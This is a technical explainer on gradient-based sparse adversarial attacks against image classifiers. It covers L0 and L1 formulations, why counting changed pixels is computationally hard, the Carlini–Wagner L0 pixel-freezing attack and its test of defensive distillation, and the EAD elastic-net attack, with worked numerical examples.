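# Gradient-based sparse attacks on image classifiers under L0 and L1 constraints

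## The optimization problem behind sparse attacks

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the image can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for one is called an attack. Most attacks alter every pixel slightly, but sparse attacks either alter only a few pixels, usually by a lot, or keep the summed size of all changes small. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compares the few-pixel case to dirt on a windshield, and *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) compares it to raindrops that reflect the sun on a stop sign. Researchers mostly run such attacks against their own and each other's classifiers to measure how much tampering a model withstands.

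A gradient-based attack computes how the classifier's output responds to a small change in each input value, and modifies the image accordingly. This requires white-box access, meaning the attacker can read the model's parameters and differentiate through it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defends this assumption as realistic because an attacker who can only query a model (the black-box setting) can train a substitute, attack it, and apply the result to the original model. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) assumes white-box access because it suits a worst-case test.

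### Logits, margin and success

Write an image as a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1. For each class j the network computes a raw score $f_j(x)$, the logit, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. (A final step, the softmax function, converts logits to probabilities without changing their order.) If y is the true class, the margin is

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

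Suppose the logits for a photograph x of a cat are 7.0 for "cat", 5.5 for "dog" and 1.0 for "truck". The margin $m(x)$ is 7.0 − 5.5 = 1.5. An attack adds a perturbation δ to the image. An untargeted attack succeeds when $m(x+\delta) < 0$, regardless of which class has overtaken the true one. A targeted attack must give a particular class t the highest logit, so if the target is "truck", changing the prediction to "dog" does not count as success.

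Carlini and Wagner considered only targeted attacks. They regarded an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. They therefore tested a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. Most later work on sparse attacks reports success rates for untargeted attacks.

### Measuring a perturbation

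Four measures of size recur. The L0 count is the number of entries of δ that are not zero. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. They can rank the same two perturbations in opposite ways:

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
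| One value changed by 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 64 values changed by 0.0125 each | 64 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |

The "L0 norm" is not actually a norm, because doubling δ doubles any norm but does not change the number of nonzero entries. This count also ignores the size of each change, so an invisible change of 0.001 counts as much as a jump from black to white. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, criticize the count for this reason and prefer measures of how concentrated a perturbation is. One of these, the Hoyer measure, is a rescaled ratio of L1 to L2 that equals 1 when a single entry is nonzero and 0 when all entries are equal. They generated attacks under norms between L1 and L2 and found the best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations at exponents of 1.3 to 1.5, rather than at 1 or 2. This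 result concerns how a perturbation looks, and the count is still needed to measure how few pixels suffice to break a model.

Researchers count the changes in a sparse attack in either pixels or features. A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue channel value at each position. A pixel is a position with all three values, and a feature is a single channel value. Turning one grey pixel bright red therefore changes one pixel and three features. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32×32 images, each with 1,024 pixels and 3,072 features. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its images are usually resized to 224×224, which gives 50,176 pixels and 150,528 features.

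Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its channels differs, and they don't consider a measure meaningful if it lets an attacker change one colour plane but not another. Croce and Hein's formula for colour images uses the same count. Cinà and colleagues let attacks set every channel value independently, and they count changed features rather than pixels.

Any perturbation of k features touches at most k pixels, and any perturbation of k pixels touches at most 3k features, so a budget of k pixels always gives the attacker more freedom than a budget of k features. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the two budgets as threat models that are not directly comparable, and its results show how much the choice can matter. Its attack, a random search that uses no gradients, was tested on a CIFAR-10 model trained on L1-limited adversarial examples for robustness.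 The attack caused errors on 81.0% of images when allowed to change 24 pixels, and on 38.3% when allowed to change 24 features. A success rate at k = 24 therefore means little unless the reader knows whether k counts pixels or features.

### Two problems

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) < 0, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

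A fixed-budget attack accepts any perturbation within a limit and tries to push the margin below zero:

$$\min_{\delta} m(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \le k, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

The L1 versions replace the count with $\|\delta\|_1$ and the limit k with a number ε. For pixel budgets, the count is the number of changed pixels. Some fixed-budget attacks maximize a training loss such as cross-entropy instead of minimizing the margin, which changes the gradients but not the aim.

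With exact solvers, the two problems would be interchangeable, because the smallest k at which the fixed-budget problem has a negative optimum is the answer to the minimum-norm problem. Real attacks are inexact, so the choice of problem matters. One minimum-norm run per image gives a result for every k, whereas Cinà and colleagues had to run the fixed-budget attacks separately at 24, 50 and 100 features. But a fixed-budget attack uses no computation on shrinking a perturbation that is already small enough.

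Both problems contain the box constraint, $x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$, which keeps every changed value within the valid range for an image. Attacks that spread tiny changes over the whole image can almost ignore this constraint and clip stray values at the end, but sparse attacks cannot, because each of their few changes is large and carries much of the effect. Modas and colleagues showed this with an L1 version of DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one. On an ImageNet network, it fooled the model on almost 100% of images while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. Clipping the values reduced the rate to 13%, and clipping at every iteration did not help either.

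### Why counting is hard

Gradient methods use a function's slope to choose each step, but the L0 count has no useful slope. It is flat everywhere except where an entry reaches zero, where it jumps. Reducing a change from 0.4 to 0.2, or to 0.1, leaves the count the same, so an algorithm cannot use the count's gradient to choose which changes to remove.

The set of permitted perturbations is also not convex, meaning that the straight line between two permitted points can leave it. For example, with two features and a budget of one, the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are permitted, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is not, because it changes both features. An attack can always return to the set by projection, which moves it to the nearest permitted point, and Croce and Hein gave an exact projection for the pixel case. But projection does not determine which part of the set to search. The set is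 a union of pieces, one for each support (the pixels or features that the perturbation changes), and a method that improves the values on one support may never find a better support.

Trying every support is feasible only for very small budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 523,776 pairs of pixels and about 178 million triples. For 20 pixels, a common budget in recent tests, there are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ supports, and the attack would still have to find the best colours for each one.

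A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid the enumeration in general. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, z), it is NP-complete to decide whether flipping at most k bits of a binary input can change the classifier's output. An algorithm that always decided this in polynomial time would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, which is widely believed impossible. The proof encodes vertex cover, the problem of choosing at most k nodes of a graph so that every edge touches one of them, in a network with only a few layers. An image attack may also use values between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies to a closely related problem rather than to the attack problem itself.

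Modas and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues both call the L0 problem NP-hard, and related problems are also hard. *Variable Selection is Hard* (2014) shows that even fitting a linear model with few variables is hard to approximate, when the algorithm may both use more variables than necessary and fit less accurately. These results all concern the worst case. *Strong NP-Hardness for Sparse Optimization with Concave Penalty Functions* (2015) notes that typical instances of the problems it studies could still be tractable under further assumptions. The L0 problem for a trained image network may well be easier than an instance constructed to encode a graph problem.

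Experiments also suggest that the problem is hard. Projected gradient descent, which alternates gradient steps with projections, gives accurate robustness estimates for L2 and L∞. Croce and colleagues found that it does not do so for L0, which they attributed to the discrete structure of the constraint set. When attacks could change 50 pixels per image on an undefended ImageNet network, the L0 version of projected gradient descent caused errors on 87.0% of images, while their random search, which uses no gradients, caused errors on 98.2%. One reason is that fully changing a pixel is a large step, and a prediction based on the gradient can be wrong over that distance.

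Since nobody can compute the true minimum for a large network, every attack returns an upper bound on it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that when a model survives an attack in testing, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak, and we can't tell which from the surviving images alone.

### L1 as the convex substitute

The usual alternative to minimizing the L0 count is to minimize the L1 norm. The set of perturbations with L1 norm at most ε is convex. In two dimensions it is a diamond with corners on the axes, and a linear function over the diamond always attains its best value at a corner, where only one coordinate is nonzero. This is why minimizing the L1 norm tends to give sparse perturbations, even though the norm doesn't count nonzero coordinates. The L1 norm also suits iterative algorithms. Elastic-net attacks, for instance, use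 soft thresholding, which shrinks each change toward zero by a fixed amount and sets changes smaller than that amount to zero.

*Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization* (Candès, Wakin and Boyd, 2007) compares two ways of choosing a solution to a system of linear equations. Finding the solution with the fewest nonzero entries generally requires an intractable combinatorial search, while finding the one with the smallest L1 norm is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Under certain conditions, the two solutions are the same.

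For neural networks, the L1 norm of the perturbation is convex, but the constraint $m(x+\delta) < 0$ generally is not, because $m$ depends on the whole network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum L1 perturbation of a ReLU network with n neurons to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. The L1 problem becomes easy only after the attack replaces the network with a simpler function near the current image, typically a linear one built from the gradient.

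Even then, minimizing the L1 norm and minimizing the L0 count can give different solutions, because the L1 norm grows with the size of each change while the L0 count depends only on how many entries change. Candès and colleagues give an example with three unknowns in which the solution (0, 1, 0) has one nonzero entry and an L1 norm of 1, but L1 minimization returns (1/3, 0, 1/3), which has two nonzero entries and an L1 norm of 2/3.

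The box constraint can also make the minimal L0 and L1 perturbations differ, as a linear classifier with three features shows. Let the margin be $m(x) = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 - 1.3$ and the input (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). The margin is 1.5, and the attack has to reduce it to zero, where any further decrease causes an error. All three weights are positive, so the attack must lower the feature values, and none can go below 0. The three features can therefore decrease by at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, respectively.

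| Feature | Weight | Room | Weight × room | Change, L1 optimum | Change, L0 optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Total change | | | | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Features changed | | | | 3 | 1 |

Minimizing the L1 norm means first changing the features that lower the margin most per unit of change. Feature 1 lowers the margin by 4 per unit, so it moves all the way to 0, which lowers the margin by 0.4. Feature 2 also moves to 0 and lowers the margin by 0.6. Feature 3 provides the remaining 0.5 of the required 1.5 by moving 0.25. All three features change, for a total of 0.55. Minimizing the number of changed features depends instead on the most each feature can lower the margin, which is its weight times the distance it can move. Feature 3 can lower the margin by up to 1.8, so it can provide the required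 1.5 alone by moving 0.75. Features 1 and 2 together can lower it by only 1.0, so neither is enough alone.

L1 thus ranks features by weight, and L0 ranks them by weight times room. The L0 rule is exact for any linear classifier with independent features, because a set of k features can reduce the margin by at most the sum of their products, and the k features with the largest products maximize that sum. Barceló and colleagues prove the corresponding rule for linear classifiers on binary inputs, where the two rankings are the same because every useful flip has size 1. The rankings can differ when features have unequal room, as pixels often do. For example, a nearly black pixel has little room if the attack needs to darken it, so changing it has little effect even if its gradient is huge.

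Without the box constraint, minimizing the L1 norm would also change a single feature in this example, but a different one. It would lower feature 1 by 0.375, to −0.275. That value is outside the valid range, and clipping it to 0 achieves only 0.4 of the 1.5 reduction needed. Clipping lowered the success rate of the L1 version of DeepFool in the same way.

### Measures of success and cost

The attack success rate at k, written ASR_k, is the share of images for which the attack causes a misclassification by changing at most k features. The median count is the median, over all images, of the smallest number of changed features the attack finds, with each failure counted as infinity. If the attack fails on more than half of the images, the median is infinite, however small the perturbations are on the rest. Cinà and colleagues tested their attack, σ-zero, on one robust CIFAR-10 model and measured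 an ASR₂₄ of 38.6%, an ASR₅₀ of 73.0% and a median of 32 features.

Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. It equals 1 − ASR_k if the success rate also covers all images and counts those the model got wrong from the start as successes. Some papers instead compute success only over images that the model first classified correctly. In that case, 90% accuracy before the attack and 80% success give a robust accuracy of 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. Scionis and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against k, since the curves of two models can cross and their ranking at one budget can reverse at another.

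In an ensemble of attacks, an image counts as broken if any one attack breaks it. Sparse-AutoAttack, the current standard for pixel budgets, is an ensemble of Sparse-RS and two variants of the gradient attack Sparse-PGD.

Computation is harder to compare. A forward pass runs the image through the network to get the logits, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Cinà and colleagues count each pass of either kind as one query. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) counts a backward pass as two forward passes. A thousand steps of a typical gradient attack therefore count as 2,000 passes under the first convention and 3,000 under the second, while 2,000 steps of a random search count as 2,000 under both. If the second convention is fairer, a comparison at equal queries gives the gradient attack 50% more computation than the random search.

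Counting passes also leaves out whatever an attack computes outside the network. In Cinà and colleagues' measurements on an ImageNet model, σ-zero and a variant of the Brendel–Bethge attack, which follows the boundary between classes, each used about 2,000 queries per image, but σ-zero took 1.18 seconds and the Brendel–Bethge variant took 231.67. An attack can also need too much memory to be usable. VFGA, which tests many candidate changes at once, needed more than 40 GB of graphics memory on the same model, while the other attacks stayed below 1 GB. Older papers seldom held these factors constant. *AttackBench* (2024) found that new attacks had routinely outperformed their predecessors in comparisons that used different set-ups, hyperparameters and numbers of passes, and proposed comparing all attacks within the same maximum number of queries.

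## The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack: eliminating pixels step by step (2016–2017)

The L0 count has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2016 repeatedly minimizes the L2 norm, which is easier. After each solution, it bars the pixels that contribute least from changing again. When the L2 attack can no longer produce the target class by changing the remaining pixels, the L0 attack returns the last successful image.

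### The L2 attack inside the loop

Given an image x and a target class t, the L2 attack looks for an image x′ that minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{j \neq t} f_j(x') - f_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The loss ℓ is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's logit. The number κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the others, and Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 in their main experiments. The loss then falls to 0 as soon as the target's logit equals the highest other logit, and after that the attack can only improve by reducing the distance. An untargeted version replaces the logit difference with the margin m(x′).

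The constant c weighs the loss against the distance. If c is tiny, the best solution is to leave the image almost unchanged, and the attack fails. If c is very large, the distance has little effect, and gradient descent may end at an image that has the target label but is needlessly far from x.

To satisfy the box constraint, the attack writes each value as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimizes w instead of x′. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image, and a standard optimizer such as Adam works without clipping. However, the slope of x′ with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey value but only about 0.02 for a value of 0.01. Values near black or white therefore respond weakly to changes in w. This is a drawback because sparse attacks often need to move pixels to or from those extremes.

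Earlier attacks commonly used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, in place of ℓ. For a target t, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to t. The cat photograph from the previous section has logits of 7.0 for "cat", 5.5 for "dog" and 1.0 for "truck". If the target is "truck", the logit loss is 6.0 and the cross-entropy is 6.2. If the attack then brings the logits to 4.0, 3.5 and 4.0, the logit loss falls to 0, but the cross-entropy is still 0.96, and raising the truck logit to 9.0 would reduce it to 0.01. Unless c is small enough to prevent it, an attack that minimizes cross-entropy therefore keeps moving the image away from the original after the network's answer has changed. Carlini and Wagner observed that cross-entropy led gradient descent to "very strong, but very distant" adversarial examples. The elastic-net attacks of 2017 kept the logit loss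 and added an L1 penalty to the distance.

### Freezing pixels

The L0 attack runs as follows:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack.
2. At the solution x + δ, compute the gradient of the loss and score each allowed pixel by its gradient times its change.
3. Freeze the least useful pixel, which returns it to its original value for good.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
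5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the L2 attack fails, and return the last image that worked.

The score estimates how much each pixel contributes to the reduction in loss. The gradient gives the effect per unit of change, and multiplying it by the change gives the pixel's total effect if the network is roughly linear over that distance. Carlini and Wagner also tried freezing the pixel with the smallest change, regardless of its gradient. This was simpler but resulted in 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

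The main baseline in 2016, the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), starts with no changed pixels and adds them step by step. Carlini and Wagner argued that shrinking the set is better because it is easier to identify unneeded pixels in a working solution than to predict which pixels will become useful.

Each run of the L2 attack needs a value of c. The paper starts with a low value, such as 10⁻⁴, and doubles it after every failure, stopping if c exceeds a limit such as 10¹⁰. The first value that succeeds is then within a factor of two of the smallest that would have worked, which keeps the distance small. The released code, Carlini's *l0_attack.py* (2016), starts at 10⁻³ and stops at 2 million, so it tries at most 31 values, with up to 1,000 gradient steps for each. By default it also carries c over from one round to the next instead of starting again from the lowest value. This makes sense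 because c usually has to rise as the attack proceeds. When fewer pixels can change, each must change more, and the squared distance grows.

Starting each round from the previous solution (a "warm start") saves more time. The best perturbation with k frozen pixels is often very similar to the best one with k + 1, so gradient descent needs far fewer steps than it would from the original image. The standalone L2 attack in the paper's first version used several random starting points, which reduced the distortion by 12% on average. The L0 loop is faster without them but more likely to settle on a poor local solution.

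### The selection rule in the paper and in the code

Taken literally, the paper's formula freezes the wrong pixel. It defines g as the gradient of the loss at x + δ and freezes the pixel i with the smallest $g_i \cdot \delta_i$. The attack works by lowering the loss, so a useful change goes against the gradient and its product is negative. Suppose pixel A changes by 0.5 and has a gradient of −2, while pixel B changes by 0.1 and has a gradient of −0.5. The products are −1.0 and −0.05, so the formula freezes A, even though A reduces the loss more. Carlini and Wagner describe the product as the reduction in loss that a pixel provides, so they evidently meant the gradient with its sign reversed.

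The formula also fails when κ = 0, because the loss is flat wherever the target class leads and its gradient there is zero for every pixel. The rule only works with the gradient of the logit difference, taken before the outer maximum replaces negative values with zero.

The code avoids the sign problem by multiplying the absolute change by the absolute gradient and freezing the pixels with the smallest products first. However, it uses the gradient of the whole objective, including the squared distance, with respect to w. It also takes this gradient at the first step where the loss has fallen to about zero. If the loss is exactly zero at that step, the classifier adds nothing to the gradient, and only the distance term remains. For a greyscale pixel that changes by $\delta_i$ and ends at $x'_i$, the score then works out as

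$$4\,x'_i(1-x'_i)\,\delta_i^2.$$

This is close to the rule that the paper rejected, which selects pixels by change alone, but it includes a factor that shrinks to zero as a pixel approaches black or white. A pixel that goes from black to mid-grey scores 0.25, while one that goes from black to 99% white scores 0.04, so the code would freeze the larger change first. It is unclear whether this version of the code produced the published counts.

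For colour images, the code adds up a pixel's three channel changes before taking the absolute value. If red rises by 0.3 and blue falls by 0.3, the total is 0, and the attack eliminates the pixel among the first even though its colour has changed a lot.

The paper also describes freezing one pixel per round, whereas the code can freeze several. The code works upward from the lowest score and stops once it has frozen a pixel with a score above 0.01, or once it has frozen at least 0.3√n pixels, where n is the number of pixels that currently differ from the original. On MNIST's 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, it can freeze nine pixels at once when all 784 differ, three when 100 differ, and one when 11 or fewer differ. Reducing the number of pixels allowed to change from 784 to 16 then takes at least about 140 rounds, compared with 768 at one pixel per round. For a 299×299 ImageNet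 image, going down to 410 pixels takes at least about 1,800 rounds.

The 0.01 threshold can make the attack much slower than that. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, adapted the attack to speech recordings and noted in a comment that the threshold removed only one sample at a time, which was not feasible for speech. His version stops at half of the largest score and can freeze up to half of the changed elements per round. It also takes absolute values before summing the channels.

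### Pixel counts and running times

The attack found an adversarial example for every image and target that Carlini and Wagner tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean number of changed pixels, including for networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence explained in the next part.

| Network | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
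| MNIST, distilled | 10 | 19 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 7.4 | 15 | 29 |

With random targets, the better of two JSMA variants changed 45 pixels on MNIST and 58 on CIFAR-10, roughly three to four times as many as the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack.

On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the attack changed a mean of 48 pixels when any wrong class counted as success, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The last figure is about 6% of the image, which is hardly sparse. The attack again succeeded on every image, while JSMA failed on all of them. The first version of the paper reported a mean of 93.7 pixels for random targets on the same network, so the settings or the choice of images must have changed the result more than fourfold.

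The changes to the digits are visible but don't resemble the target class. In one experiment, Carlini and Wagner started from an all-black image and looked for the fewest pixels they could change to make the network classify it as each digit. None of the resulting images resembled the target digit, whereas some clearly did when JSMA's inventors ran the experiment with their own attack.

Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact running times, writing that "an unfair comparison is worse than no comparison." They had made the L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster by processing hundreds of images at once on a graphics card, but had not done the same for the L0 attack. They estimated that under L0 their attacks were 2 to 10 times slower than their own optimized version of JSMA, and that no attack took longer than a few minutes per image.

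Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran Carlini and Wagner's code on 100 images per dataset and measured longer running times. They attacked each image twice, once targeting the next class in the list and once targeting the least likely class.

| Seconds per image (next class / least likely class) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 68.8 / 74.5 | 367 / 426 | 608 / 979 |
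| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 10.4 / 12.0 | 20.6 / 29.1 |
| JSMA | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.4 / 13.6 | – |

The L0 attack took roughly 30 to 90 times as long as JSMA, and up to 16 minutes per image. This differs from the original estimate probably partly because Xu and colleagues used a public library's implementation of JSMA. Batching likely also explains much of the gap between the L0 and L2 attacks. Carlini and Wagner had described the L0 attack as about as fast on the two smaller datasets as the L2 attack with one starting point, but substantially slower on ImageNet.

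The same experiment also indicates how much the pixel count depends on the network. Against MobileNet, a small ImageNet model, the attack reached the least likely class by changing 0.5% of the pixels, or about 250, compared with the 5,200 on Inception v3.

The few pixels that remain after elimination usually stand out from their neighbours, which makes them easy to filter out. Xu and colleagues passed the attacked images through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a 2×2 neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, this restored the correct label for 88% of the images when the target was the next class and 85% when it was the least likely class. On ImageNet, it restored 85% in both cases. The attack didn't account for the filter, so these results don't show how well the filter would work against an attack that did.

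### Defensive distillation as a test case

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks partly to test defensive distillation, then one of the few defences with strong reported results. Its inventors had argued for its security mainly in terms of the L0 count, and reported that it cut attacks' success rate from 95% to 0.5%.

The defence trains two networks with the same architecture, dividing all logits by a temperature T, such as 100, before the softmax converts them to probabilities. The first network learns the task and then labels the training images with its probabilities for all classes, for example 80% "seven" and 20% "one" for an ambiguous digit. The second network learns from these labels and runs without the division at test time.

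Since training divides the logits by 100, the second network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. Without the division, logits this large make the softmax produce probabilities very close to 0 or 1. If the cat photograph's logits became 700, 550 and 100, the probability of "truck" would be about e⁻⁶⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of that probability also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it can't make progress.

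The JSMA variant that uses probabilities fails for this reason. The variant that uses logits has usable gradients but fails because it treats changes in all logits as equally important. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but also raises by 15 the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted, the attack rejects the change. Distillation magnifies such irrelevant differences.

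The Carlini–Wagner loss uses logits directly and compares the target class only with the highest-scoring other class. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the loss by 100, and making c 100 times smaller cancels this exactly. The L0 attack therefore succeeded on every distilled image. It needed 9% to 25% more pixels than on the ordinary networks, depending on the dataset and target. Carlini and Wagner described this as almost no added value.

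They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as the original work had found. For the L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the mean distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, practically zero. Distillation had disabled particular attacks without removing the adversarial examples. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become uninformative or misleading while nearby adversarial examples still exist.

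### Minimal, but not necessarily minimum

Carlini and Wagner describe the final set of pixels as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)," meaning that no pixel can be dropped from it, but a different, smaller set might also work. The loop can miss the minimum because it never unfreezes a pixel, and because the L2 solution it uses to choose which pixels to freeze is a poor indicator of which pixels a sparse solution would use. The squared L2 norm favors many small changes over one large one, so the early rounds show how useful each pixel is for a small change rather than a large one.

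A linear classifier with three features shows how this goes wrong. Let the margin be $4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 - 2.7$ and the input (0.3, 0.4, 0.9), which gives a margin of 1.5 that the attack must reduce to zero. The features can only usefully decrease, by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Feature 3 can do the job alone by falling 0.75. The elimination loop, with the sign of the score corrected, proceeds differently:

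| Round | L2 solution (decrease in each allowed feature) | Reduction in margin from each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207, 0.155, 0.103 | 0.83, 0.47, 0.21 | Freeze feature 3 |
| 2 | 0.24, 0.18 | 0.96, 0.54 | Freeze feature 2 |
| 3 | Feature 1 needs 0.375 but has only 0.3 | – | Fail; return features 1 and 2 |

Feature 3 has the smallest weight, so the L2 solution changes it least and the loop freezes it in the first round. The large range over which it could change would have mattered only in later rounds. The resulting set, features 1 and 2, is minimal because neither is enough alone, but it has twice as many features as necessary.

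The final set of changed pixels may not even be minimal, because the loop stops at its first failure without checking whether freezing a different pixel would have worked. If the code freezes several pixels in one round and the L2 attack then fails, it returns the previous solution without trying to freeze fewer of them. The L2 attack can also fail when changing the remaining pixels could produce an adversarial example, since gradient descent may not find it.

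Independent tests suggest that the gap is large in practice. Croce and Hein ran the attack on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, alongside their own random search, which tries extreme colours at individual pixels and combines the most promising changes. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 87.9% of the images with a median of 44 changed pixels, while the search succeeded on 97.38% with a median of 7. Carlini and Wagner had reported complete success on MNIST, so the public implementation they used, or its settings, may account for some of this difference. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image, but its median was 11 pixels, compared with 2 for the search. The search succeeded on 99.56% of those images, so its lower median doesn't come from leaving out the difficult ones.

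## Elastic-net attacks: mixing L1 and L2 penalties (2017–2018)

The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack needs many rounds because minimizing the L2 norm does little to keep any pixel unchanged. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) adds an L1 penalty to the objective, so the same gradient steps that produce an adversarial example also return unhelpful pixels to their original values. EAD stands for "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks", after the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties to select variables in a regression.

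### The objective

For an original image x, an attacked image x′ and the perturbation δ = x′ − x, EAD minimizes

$$c \cdot \ell(x') + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here ℓ is Carlini and Wagner's logit loss, and c again weighs the loss against the distance. The constant β sets the weight of the L1 norm relative to the squared L2 norm.

The two distance terms treat small changes differently. The slope of δ² is 2δ, which fades as a change shrinks, so an L2 attack gains almost nothing by removing the last trace of it. The slope of β|δ| is β however small the change is. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, with slope $g_i$ for feature i, the best change has size

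$$|\delta_i| = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(c|g_i| - \beta,\; 0)$$

before clipping. Any feature with $c|g_i| \le \beta$ keeps exactly its original value. With β = 0, every feature with a nonzero gradient changes, in proportion to that gradient, and the objective is that of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack.

### Why the tanh substitution stops working

Chen and colleagues first tried Carlini and Wagner's substitution, x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), with an L1 penalty added. For a change δ to a pixel value, the penalty |δ| has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1. A gradient step from just above zero overshoots the corner and the next step goes back over it, so δ hardly ever becomes exactly zero. Soft thresholding solves this, but it needs a penalty that is a plain absolute value in the variable being optimized. After the substitution, the penalty is |½(tanh(w) + 1) − x|, which has no comparably simple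 step.

On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced EAD's average L1 distortion from 22.63 to 13.56, but reduced the tanh version's only from 22.46 to 22.27. On CIFAR-10, the same change reduced EAD's average L1 distortion from 13.39 to 8.11 and the tanh version's from 13.62 to 11.51. Replacing Adam with other standard optimizers did not help the tanh version.

### One iteration

EAD optimizes the pixel values directly. It keeps two images, the current candidate x′ and an auxiliary image y that runs slightly ahead of it. Both start at the original x. Each iteration has four steps:

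1. Compute the gradient of the smooth part of the objective, $c\,\ell + \|\delta\|_2^2$, at y, and move against it by a step size α to reach z.
2. Apply soft thresholding towards the original image. If a value in z is within β of the original, restore the original; otherwise move it β closer.
3. Clip the values to the range from 0 to 1. The result is the new x′.
4. Add momentum by setting y to the new x′ plus k/(k+3) times the difference between the new and the previous x′, where k is the iteration number, starting at 0.

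Steps 1 and 2 alone form the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). In *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, Beck and Teboulle (2009) added momentum and named the result FISTA. They proved that for convex problems, the error after k iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/k² with FISTA, compared with 1/k for ISTA. EAD uses FISTA, but this guarantee doesn't apply because a neural network's loss isn't convex.

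Consider two greyscale pixels in the first iteration, with β = 0.001 and EAD's starting step size of α = 0.01:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.5000 | 0.2000 |
| Gradient | −0.80 | 0.06 |
| After the gradient step | 0.5080 | 0.1994 |
| After soft thresholding | 0.5070 | 0.2000 |

Pixel A moves by 0.008, which the threshold reduces by 0.001 to 0.007. Pixel B moves by only 0.0006, less than the threshold, so it returns to 0.2. Clipping changes nothing here, but if A had started at 0.995, it would have reached 1.002 and clipping would have set it to 1.

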